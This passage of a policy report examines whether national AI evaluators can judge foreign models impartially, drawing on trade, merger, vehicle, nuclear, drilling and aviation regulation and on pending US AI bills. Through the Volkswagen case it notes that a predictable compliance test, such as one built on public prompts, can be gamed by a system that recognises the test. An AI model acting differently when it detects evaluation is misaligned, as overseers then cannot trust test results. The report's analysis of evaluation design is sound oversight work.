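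One of those choices is how to treat a company that doesn't supply all the data the department asks for. The department can then use other information that is unfavourable to the company, including figures from the American companies that complained. Without this rule, a company could hide its dumping by refusing to answer. But the requests are long and the deadlines short, so a small foreign company may fail to comply even if it has nothing to hide. If firm B refused to give CAISSI its unreleased model because of CAISSI's intelligence work, a similar rule would let CAISSI presume that the model was unsafe.

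Counting rules matter here too. For many years the department used a method called zeroing. Suppose a foreign company charges $100 at home and makes four sales in America, at $90, $95, $105 and $110. Its average American price is also $100, so on average it isn't dumping. With zeroing, officials count the $10 and $5 shortfalls on the first two sales but treat the other two as zero instead of letting them offset the shortfalls. Even though all the prices are accurate, this gives $15 of dumping on $400 of sales, a margin of 3.75%. Investigators now drop cases with margins below 2%. The World Trade Organization's judges ruled against American zeroing several times, and also against a European version.

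The evidence doesn't show that the move to a more promotional department caused all of this. The law that led to the move also changed the rules and the deadlines, so the cases before and after 1980 aren't really comparable. American companies may also have brought different complaints once they expected to win, and the margins rose gradually over two decades. Still, the record shows that a department close to domestic industry can become steadily harsher on foreign firms through technical decisions that few outsiders notice.

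Antidumping cases differ from AI testing in important ways. Antidumping law exists to protect domestic producers, and only foreign companies can be found guilty, so there are no rulings on American companies for comparison. CAISI is also part of NIST, whose scientists have a strong tradition of neutral measurement, and not the part of the department that handles trade complaints. I expect that tradition to protect CAISI's measurements better than its judgements about what they mean.

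### European merger control

Some public bodies that judge foreign firms are no harder on them than on domestic ones. The European Commission reviews large mergers and can block those that would harm competition in the EU. American politicians have often accused it of protecting European companies, most loudly in 2001, when it blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell after American officials had approved it.

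Anu Bradford, Robert Jackson and Jonathon Zytnick (2018) tested this accusation in *Is E.U. Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, using more than 5,000 mergers that companies notified to the Commission between 1990 and 2014. After allowing for other differences between deals, they found no evidence of systematic protectionism. If anything, the Commission was less likely to challenge a deal when the buyer was foreign.

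An earlier study, *Is European M&A Regulation Protectionist?* by Nihat Aktas, Eric de Bodt and Richard Roll (2007), reached the opposite conclusion. It used share prices to identify which large mergers in the 1990s investors expected to hurt European rivals, and found that the Commission was more likely to intervene against a foreign buyer when those rivals stood to lose. I give the later study more weight because it covers far more deals and a longer period, but it measures something slightly different. A regulator could be fair to foreign buyers on average and still be protective in the few cases that its industry cares about most. Companies that expect a hostile reception may also never propose a deal, and those deals appear in neither study.

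National governments in the same countries behaved differently. Serdar Dinc and Isil Erel (2013), in *Economic Nationalism in Mergers and Acquisitions*, examined how EU governments reacted to large takeover attempts between 1997 and 2006. Governments widely preferred domestic owners to foreign ones, and their opposition affected whether deals went through and discouraged later foreign bids. So European officials could favour their own countries, but the Commission's merger officials had a different job and answered to different people.

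Several features of that job may explain the difference. The staff come from many countries and have no single national industry to protect. They publish reasons for their decisions, and companies can challenge these in court. In 2002 the court overturned three of the Commission's merger bans within a few months, which gave officials good reason to be careful. In 2019 the Commission blocked a merger between Germany's Siemens and France's Alstom that both governments wanted, although one famous case is weak evidence.

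The merger officials' record may not apply to the EU AI Office, which is the obvious AI counterpart because it belongs to the same Commission. Their task is to protect competition, whereas the AI Office also has to support European AI. Their record is a better guide to a new international body with staff from many countries, published reasons and a court above it, though rival governments might not agree to create one.

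### Car approval and the Volkswagen case

The European system for approving cars is a useful test of what happens when countries accept each other's decisions. A manufacturer applies to the authority of one EU country, and if that authority approves the new car model, the manufacturer can sell it in every EU country. An AI agreement under which every state accepts the findings of firm A's home evaluator would work in much the same way.

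Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test. The cars kept their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, within the limit during the test but emitted far more on the road. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, which is part of the transport ministry, approved many of these cars without noticing the software.

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid West Virginia University to run a small study, driving three diesel cars in the United States with measuring equipment on board. In the results, published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within the limit. Californian and federal regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year, until the company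 admitted the deception in September 2015.

Partiality towards a national champion can't fully explain why the home authority didn't find the software. British, Spanish and Luxembourg authorities had also approved cars from the Volkswagen group without finding it. American regulators had done the same for several years, even though they had no reason to protect German industry. All of these authorities relied on a predictable laboratory test that a manufacturer could prepare for. A compliance test with 300 public prompts would have the same weakness, whoever ran it.

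A better sign of partiality is how the authorities treated domestic and foreign carmakers once they knew what to look for. European Commission researchers had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory, yet national authorities did little about it. In 2016 the Commission took legal action against Germany, Britain, Spain and Luxembourg for failing to penalise Volkswagen. That year German officials also accused Fiat of selling cars that reduced their emission controls after 22 minutes, when the official test lasted about 20. The Italian authorities, who had approved the cars, defended them, and the Commission had to mediate.

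The American regulators may also have had a reason to be partial, since Volkswagen was a foreign competitor of American carmakers. But in 1998 they had acted against a group of mostly American engine makers for similar tricks. Nobody had to trust them about Volkswagen either, because any laboratory with the right equipment could drive the cars and measure the exhaust.

In 2018 the EU adopted a new regulation, which has applied since September 2020. National authorities still approve cars, and manufacturers can still choose which authority to ask. But each country must now check a minimum number of cars already on the market, and the officials who do this must be independent of those who grant approvals. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls throughout the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

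I expect this second check to work well for AI models that anyone can buy or download, but much less well for unreleased models. West Virginia University needed only three ordinary cars, whereas no university can rent a model that exists only inside firm A.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

The cases differ in several ways at once, so we can't isolate the effect of any one condition. The table compares the conditions that seem most relevant.

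| Field | Who chose or controlled the judges | Could others check the verdict? | Partiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure skating | National federations | Other judges saw the same performance | Yes, with vote trading |
| Ski jumping | An international body | Other judges saw the same performance | Yes, but other judges partly offset it |
| Sovereign ratings | Mostly private companies | Only partly, because forecasts involve judgement | Yes, but fundamentals mattered more |
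| US dumping cases | A department close to domestic industry | Courts and trade panels, often years later | Harsher over time; the cause is disputed |
| EU mergers | A multinational body | Courts, with published reasons | None found in the largest study |
| EU car approval before 2018 | National authorities | Yes, with road tests, but few people ran them | Likely in enforcement; less clear in the original approvals |

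Skating judges were partial even though anyone in the arena could see the performance, so being able to check a verdict isn't enough to prevent partiality. Whether a judge faces consequences for being partial, such as losing an Olympic appointment or having a court overturn the decision, seems to matter more. Publishing test logs for AI models would therefore do more good if someone with power over the evaluators read them.

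AI evaluators currently resemble the skating judges and the old car authorities more than the Commission's merger officials, because they answer to national governments and no court reviews their findings about foreign models. They have an advantage over skating judges in that they can repeat the same test on a model thousands of times.

Researchers will also find it much harder to detect partiality in AI verdicts than in merger decisions, because there will be so few AI verdicts. Suppose domestic and foreign firms break the rules equally often, but an evaluator finds a breach in 30% of domestic cases and 50% of foreign ones. A researcher would need about 90 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even this serious a bias at the usual standard of statistical significance. CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations of all kinds by May 2026. With 20 domestic and 20 foreign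 cases, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

The researcher would also have to know that the two groups of firms broke the rules equally often, which is what the evaluators would be arguing about. Grading the same responses twice avoids both problems, because each response is a separate piece of evidence and both evaluators see the same one. If evaluators from rival countries graded a few thousand responses with the firms' names removed, and then again with the names visible, the results could reveal bias within weeks. Waiting for enough finished cases could take many years, and by then states would already have punished some firms based on those verdicts.

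## Separating promotion from oversight: forms and results in other industries

After a disaster, critics usually notice that the agency responsible for safety was also helping the industry to grow, and politicians move one of the two jobs to another agency, seldom waiting for statistics on bias. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012) describes this pattern in offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and in Japanese nuclear power after Fukushima. The United States had already separated the two jobs in its own nuclear agency in 1974. In aviation, Congress kept the agency whole in 1996 and changed its instructions instead.

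Separation has probably helped, but less than its supporters hoped. The new regulators still depended on companies for information. Since 2025, the Trump administration has also weakened the separation in US nuclear power and partly reversed it in US offshore drilling.

### Four forms of separation

Separation of functions means assigning promotion and judgement, or investigation and decision, to different people or bodies. Separating promotion from judgement addresses the problem that an official who promotes a firm has a reason to clear it. Separating investigation from decision addresses a different problem. An investigator who has spent six months attacking a firm's model has a reason to want it to fail, whatever the ministry thinks, because a pass would make the work look wasted.

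Governments use four main forms, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Separate staff within one agency. Different employees do the two jobs but answer to the same head.
2. A separate agency in the same department. The regulator has its own head, and one minister supervises both agencies.
3. A different department. The promoting minister loses authority over the regulator, though both ministers still answer to the head of government.
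4. An independent statutory body. A law fixes its members' terms and limits the reasons for dismissing them.

The ranking depends on how far up the government you have to go to find somebody in charge of both promotion and oversight. It is inexact because a career official may be freer than a commissioner if the minister can't easily fire the official but the president can easily fire the commissioner.

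The best-known rule on separate staff is section 554(d) of the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which covers formal hearings within an agency. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it or advise on the decision, except as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings. The official who runs the hearing may not work under an investigator or prosecutor. A Department of Energy rule on nuclear safety penalties (eCFR, *Separation of functions*) also bars anyone who reports to the investigator from taking part in the decision.

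Section 554(d) has a large gap because it exempts agency heads. According to a description quoted by the appeals court in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), the commission issues a complaint against a company, one of its attorneys presents the evidence, and a judge it has named hears the case. The commissioners then decide whether their own complaint was right.

If the American AI evaluator worked this way, the tester who found that an attack succeeded 2% of the time on firm B's model would present the result, and a colleague would decide whether firm B had broken the agreement. This would protect firm B from a tester who badly wanted to win, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict between promotion and oversight, because both employees would work for the Commerce Department.

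Disclosure and recusal are easier to adopt, but they don't separate promotion from oversight. An evaluator that discloses its ministry's interest in a firm gives other states a reason to doubt its verdict on that firm, but it still issues the verdict. Recusal removes one person from one case, so it can't resolve a conflict that involves the whole ministry.

### Two international rules

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, requires each member state to give its nuclear regulator adequate authority, skills, money and staff. Each state must also take appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

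Article 8 is loosely worded. It calls for separate functions but not separate ministries, and it does not define "effective". Japan belonged to the convention while its regulator was part of the industry ministry. In 2007, visiting reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged that regulator to be effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency, and suggested only that Japanese law could make this clearer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, hardly anyone would have agreed. Member states question each other's reports at regular meetings, but they cannot punish a country that ignores Article 8.

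The convention also avoids the hardest part of the AI problem. Each regulator judges the plants in its own country, so China never has to rely on the American regulator's opinion of a Chinese reactor.

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, defined three types of body. Cenosco, a vendor in the inspection business, describes type A as a third party, type B as a separate part of an organisation that inspects for its parent, and type C as part of an organisation that keeps its inspectors apart from its other activities. The new edition keeps type A and replaces the other two with "type non-A", as iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020* also notes.

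*ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation authority, NATA, sets out the conditions for type A and non-A inspection bodies. A type A body and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the item they inspect, or "similar competitive items". The body can't belong to a legal entity that does any of this, or report to the same senior managers as such an entity unless those managers have no way to influence the inspection. A non-A body must separate inspection from its other work, and the same person normally may not both design and inspect an item.

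The words about competing items would matter a great deal to firm B. If AISI had helped to design firm A's filter, then under the type A conditions it could not inspect that filter or firm B's rival filter. Under the non-A conditions it could inspect both, as long as the employee who worked on firm A's filter didn't inspect that one.

Most national AI evaluators would have trouble qualifying as type A if the "legal entity" were the whole government, since governments buy and use AI models. But the ties the standard lists are nearly all commercial. A minister who simply wants a particular AI firm to do well neither makes nor owns its model, so only the standard's general ban on letting "commercial, financial or other pressures" compromise impartiality would apply. An AI agreement that copied only the list would therefore not cover conflicts arising from a mandate to promote the industry.

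### American nuclear power

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible both for encouraging them to build reactors and for licensing the reactors and keeping them safe. The commission tried the mildest remedy first, putting its regulatory staff under a separate director in 1961. The director reported to the commissioners instead of the manager in charge of development, but the commissioners still ran both sides.

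The split came from several pressures rather than a single accident. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, critics complained that the safety rules might not prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. In long hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the government's own experts questioned the rules on emergency cooling. The oil crisis gave politicians another reason to act, because many wanted one agency for energy research. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

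Congress also gave the new commission unusually strong protection, described in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026), a summary of a meeting of former commissioners and senior staff. The five commissioners are confirmed by the Senate and serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. Decisions need a majority vote with at least three members present. Under the 1974 law the president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

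The split didn't immediately produce a tough regulator. Many of the NRC's first employees came from the old commission and brought their habits with them. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated found the NRC preoccupied with licensing new plants. The investigators thought independence had made the agency slow and hard to hold to account, so they proposed replacing its five commissioners with one administrator whom the president could dismiss.

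Even so, foreign governments later came to admire the NRC. Participants in Bowen and Ponangi's meeting recalled other countries' regulators asking it to help them gain more authority at home. One participant said that American officials on missions abroad tended to ask early on whether the local regulator was truly independent.

The independence of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) might now be questioned, even though Congress has not repealed the 1974 split between regulating and promoting nuclear power. President Trump fired Commissioner Chris Hanson in June 2025. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House reviews the NRC's significant draft rules before the public sees them, and that the president settles any disagreement between the two. Officials from the Department of Energy, whose job is to advance nuclear power, sit on a committee that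 steers the NRC's reorganisation. Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the commission makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House.

Supporters think the NRC has finally sped up. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) lists a construction permit for TerraPower's Natrium plant and a licence renewal for the Robinson plant in under twelve months. Quick decisions aren't necessarily careless, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, partly credited a law that Congress passed in 2024. Political control hasn't always made the process faster. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but the White House was still reviewing it the following February.

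The Supreme Court then weakened independent commissions in general. On June 29, 2026, it ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress can't stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now likely dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will too. On the same day, the court upheld protection from at-will dismissal for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's distinct history.

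Congress can still require Senate confirmation of members, a quorum, or a supermajority for some decisions. These rules make it harder for a president to get a particular decision quickly, but they don't prevent the president from firing a commissioner over a vote. An American body that judged AI companies therefore probably could not have the protection from removal that Congress gave NRC commissioners in 1974.

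### Offshore drilling

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The agency leased areas of seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their rigs and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the agency would be broken up. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports that he thought the agency's three missions conflicted.

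By October 2011 there were three agencies, for leasing, safety and revenue, but all of them stayed in the Interior Department. The same secretary was therefore still responsible for both increasing oil production and preventing accidents, and could decide which mattered more in a given year.

On July 10, 2026, the Department of the Interior put leasing and safety back together. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, leaves revenue collection in a separate office to avoid conflicts of interest. According to the order, the split created duplicate managers and computer systems in agencies whose regional staff already shared locations. The order keeps the safety rules the department adopted after the spill, and presents the merger as a way to advance the presidential administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

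The department is only partly right in its main argument, that reviews of the disaster traced its root causes to failures by companies and not to the structure of the MMS. The presidential commission on the spill blamed decisions by BP and its contractors for the blowout, but it also criticised the regulator and recommended an independent safety agency. Two senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate the merger, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office. Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026) reports that environmentalists also objected.

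Less than two months after the merger, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported that the combined agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was leaving for Halliburton, the oilfield services company that had supplied the cement for the Deepwater Horizon well. Nothing suggests that Giacona did the company any favours, and officials also leave single-purpose regulators for the industries they oversee. Still, his move is an awkward start for an agency that has to convince people it can police drilling.

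Nobody can say with confidence whether the break-up made drilling safer. No comparable spill happened in American waters during the nearly 15 years it lasted, but only one had happened in the MMS's 28 years. If such spills occur at random at that rate, the chance of having none in 14.75 years is 59% (e^(−14.75/28)), even if the reform had no effect.

### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulation and promotion during their careers. In 2011 it emerged that NISA had asked power companies to send supporters to public meetings about nuclear projects, to help win public support for the plants it inspected.

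In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

NISA's position in the ministry explains only part of the failure. One participant in Bowen and Ponangi's meeting observed that TEPCO's engineers had known of the risk of a 16-metre tsunami and that the regulator took no action. TEPCO had calculated roughly that height in 2008 but gave NISA the figure only four days before the tsunami. A more demanding regulator would have asked for such a calculation years earlier, but moving NISA to another ministry would not by itself have given it the figure.

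By August 2011 Japan's government planned to put a new safety agency in the Environment Ministry, according to Carrigan. Parliament eventually created a more independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012. It is formally attached to the ministry, but its five commissioners have fixed terms and make their own decisions. The law also restricts its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power.

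The authority wrote stricter standards and made every reactor pass a new review before it could restart. In 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath. Of the four reforms, this one has the best evidence of a regulator acting against its industry's wishes. The accident must be part of the reason, since it frightened voters and politicians so much that even NISA might have become stricter.

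Pressure to promote nuclear power returned as Japan worried about energy supplies. In 2023 the authority voted four to one to approve changes that would let some reactors run for more than 60 years. The dissenting commissioner, Akira Ishiwatari, objected publicly that no new safety knowledge justified the change. His fixed term made it easier to object, but he didn't persuade the other commissioners.

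### Aviation and the 737 MAX

From its founding in 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to both promote civil aviation and keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Investigators criticised the FAA for supervising the airline poorly and for failing to require fire protection in cargo holds like the one where the fire began. Critics suspected that officials had been lenient with ValuJet because they liked how new low-cost airlines were reducing fares.

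That October Congress took most of the promotional language out of the FAA's mandate and made safety its highest priority. The agency kept its staff, its place in the Transportation Department and a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict and did not intend to change how the FAA worked. Because the reform transferred no functions, it was weaker than any of the four forms of separation.

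Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the program much more powerful during development, increasing how far it could move the tail stabiliser from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Important FAA officials didn't know this when the agency approved the aircraft in 2017.

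Boeing employees did much of the approval work. American law allows the FAA to delegate checks to a manufacturer's staff, who know the aircraft far better than outsiders do. The agency could never afford to hire enough engineers to replace them. A few dozen FAA staff supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees with these duties. A House committee later published the results of a 2016 internal Boeing survey, in which 39% of respondents said they had sometimes felt undue pressure.

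The FAA's dependence on Boeing wasn't the only problem. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them. A company can lie to any regulator, but the lie is more likely to work if the regulator does little of its own testing. The FAA also made a questionable decision of its own. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

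Congress had removed the promotion duty 22 years before the first crash, so the old mandate can't explain much of this. The FAA relied on Boeing for knowledge and labour, and legislators had repeatedly pressed it to delegate more so that American manufacturers could bring aircraft to market sooner. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees do the checks, and banned managers from interfering with them.

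An AI evaluator could be in a similar position if firm A's engineers ran most of the tests or were the only people who could explain how the filters work. Moving the evaluator out of a trade ministry wouldn't reduce that dependence, because the move wouldn't give it more engineers of its own.

### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Disasters are a poor guide to whether combined agencies do worse, because agencies that avoid disasters don't face hearings about their structure. Carrigan looked for a broader comparison in a Harvard doctoral thesis, which became a 2017 book of the same name.

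The White House budget office rated around 1,000 federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan took the results part of each rating, which measured how far a programme had achieved its goals, and combined these ratings into scores for 144 agencies.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has another major job | 38 | 47.9 |

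The agencies with both kinds of job scored 9 points lower than all the others together, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time. The gap was slightly larger, at 9.5 points, after Carrigan adjusted for funding and political leanings, and just as large in a comparison of agencies within the same department. The groups still overlap a good deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen combined agency would outscore a randomly chosen agency of another type about 37% of the time.

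The scores measure whether agencies met their stated goals, which is different from measuring whether they prevented harms such as oil spills. Officials in George W. Bush's White House also gave clearly higher marks to agencies with conservative reputations. Carrigan allowed for that bias, but it was large enough to make the ratings look less neutral. The sample also includes only 11 pure regulators, so most of the comparison is with agencies that don't regulate at all.

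Carrigan's most surprising result is that the combined agencies fell short across all their work, averaging 49.0 on regulation and 48.2 on everything else. If promotion had crowded out regulation, they should have regulated badly but done their other jobs well. Carrigan attributes the shortfall partly to staff being less sure what their agency was for. About 29% of employees at combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. That difference seems too small to explain much of the shortfall.

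These figures are evidence of confusion more than of favouritism. A confused evaluator would make more mistakes about both firm A and firm B. The favouritism that worries firm B's government could exist in an agency with excellent scores, and Carrigan's data can't be used to detect it.

#### The challenge to the usual story about the MMS

Carrigan thinks it is too simple to say, as the usual account does, that the MMS neglected safety because it was selling leases to oil companies and collecting money from them. The agency had in effect already separated revenue collection from offshore work internally. The revenue staff, who were involved in its most notorious misconduct, worked in a separate division that operated mainly from Colorado, while most of the offshore staff were around the Gulf. To blame the spill on revenue collection, one would have to show how the revenue staff in Colorado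 influenced the inspectors in Louisiana.

Carrigan also argues that two jobs with conflicting goals may need much of the same information. Officials who decide where companies may drill ought to know what can go wrong there, and inspectors learn a lot from the geological work behind a lease. The two groups may never talk if they work in different agencies. Politics mattered as well, because elected politicians and the public wanted more drilling. *Why Agencies Fail*, an academic blog post, argues more bluntly that the MMS did exactly what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up BP's permit.

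This correction is useful, but it doesn't clear the inspectors. In May 2010 the department's inspector general reported that some inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted gifts from the companies they inspected, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with it. The case is also stronger for revenue than for leasing. Leasing and safety gain the most from sharing information, but they also conflict the most. The 2026 merger may therefore both improve coordination and weaken safety.

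If politicians were the main source of the pressure, breaking up the agency could have only a limited effect, because the same members of Congress voted on the new agencies' budgets.

### What each form removes

The US auditing standards' seven threats to independence help to show how much each form of separation achieves.

| Form | Threats it reduces | Threats it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staff within one agency | Self-review, because those who advised or investigated don't decide | Undue influence from a head who controls everyone's career |
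| Separate agency, same department | The structural threat from a head with two duties | Undue influence from the minister |
| Different department | Undue influence from the promoting ministry | Pressure from the head of government, and any interest the new ministry has |
| Independent statutory body | Undue influence through dismissal, if courts uphold fixed terms | Pressure through budgets and new appointments |

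A stronger form of separation doesn't automatically include the weaker ones. The Federal Trade Commission is an independent statutory body, but it still needs section 554(d) to keep its prosecutors out of its decisions. An independent AI commission could likewise let the same employee advise firm A on a filter in March and judge that filter in June, unless its rules forbade this.

Several threats come from the company, and none of the four forms of separation removes them. An evaluator that fears losing early access to firm A's models will have that fear whichever ministry it belongs to. Working with the same engineers for years breeds familiarity, although rotating testers between companies would help. And if firm A's staff carry out the tests, the company is partly judging itself.

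None of the four forms removes evaluators' national ties. The members of an independent American commission would still be Americans, appointed by their own government, with neighbours who may work for firm A. Reformers of nuclear and offshore drilling regulation did not face this problem, because those regulators judged companies operating in their own territory, for the benefit of people who lived there.

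Aviation did have to deal with it, because countries had long relied heavily on each other's approvals of new aircraft. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other major regulators. The United States cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. China's regulator may have been more careful, but China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, and a Chinese state-owned company was developing a competitor to the 737. The FAA, for its part, was judging one of America's largest exporters.

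## How the functions of AI evaluators could be separated

Several proposals in Washington would reorganise the American evaluator or give part of its work to private auditors. Some would fix weaknesses such as a company's freedom to refuse a test. But the proposals would do little to convince firm B's government, because the people in charge would still answer to the American president or to the companies. A design has to divide the work between countries as well as between departments to persuade a rival state.

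None of the American bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported on September 17, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, when a new Congress begins, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Writing the American center into law

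The most modest proposal, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the center by statute, inside NIST, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A Commerce Secretary could then no longer abolish it or rewrite its main duties by issuing a press statement. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for the bill in June but put off changes to the center's funding (Roll Call, 2026).

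The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) lets the center's director decide whether to publish an evaluation, and also lets the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Had such a law been in force, officials would have found it harder to justify the publication pause of June 2026. But the Secretary appoints the director, and the text sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal. A Secretary who disliked a report on a firm could therefore replace the director who decides whether to publish it.

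The bill would also make the promotion mandate more durable. One of the center's three activities would be to support "continued leadership in the United States" in AI research, development and evaluation. Another version of the bill, also from the House Science Committee, would direct the center to "ensure" that leadership.

Firm B would fare worse under the bill than it does today, because the center could make testing agreements only with organisations outside "foreign adversary" countries, a legal category covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The center would still evaluate models from those countries. The bill's clause on working with foreign institutes excludes the same countries, so if a Chinese institute were to repeat an American test under an international agreement, the center would probably need new legal authority to exchange the data.

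The committee's text of the bill allows a study of moving the center out of NIST but does not require one, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for it. The study would cover only moves within the Commerce Department, so the Secretary, who promotes American exports, would stay in charge either way. Leaving NIST could even expose the center to more political pressure. The bill requires the center's publications to follow NIST's internal review procedures where practicable, and having scientists review each other's measurements gives some protection against a Secretary who wants a different result.

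### Moving the work to another department

According to Transformer, some members of the House have discussed a bigger move, to the Department of Energy, War or State, because they think the Commerce Department's mission of creating economic growth can conflict with safety.

The Department of Energy is the most serious candidate. It has national security expertise and supercomputers, and in September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a federal programme there to assess advanced AI. They argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill would require developers to take part, so the evaluator would no longer depend on their goodwill.

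Moving testing from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department would take it away from the officials who promote American AI abroad. But the Energy Department has its own interest in the industry, because several frontier developers are partners in its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Its laboratories also design nuclear weapons. Even if the move benefited Americans, firm B's government would be less willing to let those laboratories examine an unreleased model than to let the Commerce Department do so.

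The other two departments have more obvious conflicts of interest. The Department of War buys AI for military use and has quarrelled publicly with Anthropic. The State Department knows how to negotiate with firm B's government, and might therefore trade a compliance finding for a concession on another issue.

Other proposals would add laboratory capacity without changing who is in charge. MeriTalk reports that the Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators introduced in February 2026, would write the center into law and create testbeds for the national laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory, run by an outside organisation, that could pay better than the civil service and would be "independent of commercial interests". That independence would be an improvement, but the laboratory would also support export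 promotion and help American companies to "remain the trusted source for global AI solutions". Even if its scientists held no shares in an AI company, the department sponsoring them would still want that company to sell more.

### Auditors whom developers hire

Other proposals would take much of the judging away from government. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the American center license private "independent verification organizations" and require every large developer to hire one. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the center would sit in the Commerce Department, with $100 million a year for three years. Transformer reports that this would take it out of NIST. In answers about the draft, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) argues that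 private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

The center would then supervise auditors without judging firm A itself. But the draft would also let the center charge fees to auditors and large developers, so part of its budget would come from the companies under review. The draft would protect auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which would remove one reason for them to be careful. It would also have NIST and the Energy Department advocate American standards abroad, in coalitions that exclude China unless the US Trade Representative certifies that China complies with world trade rules.

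Nobody had introduced the whole draft when Transformer wrote about it, largely because it had lost most Democratic support over its plan to override state laws. In July 2026 the sponsors introduced the part on auditors separately, as the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor would have a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. A company could no longer end an awkward investigation by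 leaving a voluntary agreement, and it couldn't ask for changes to the report before the government saw it.

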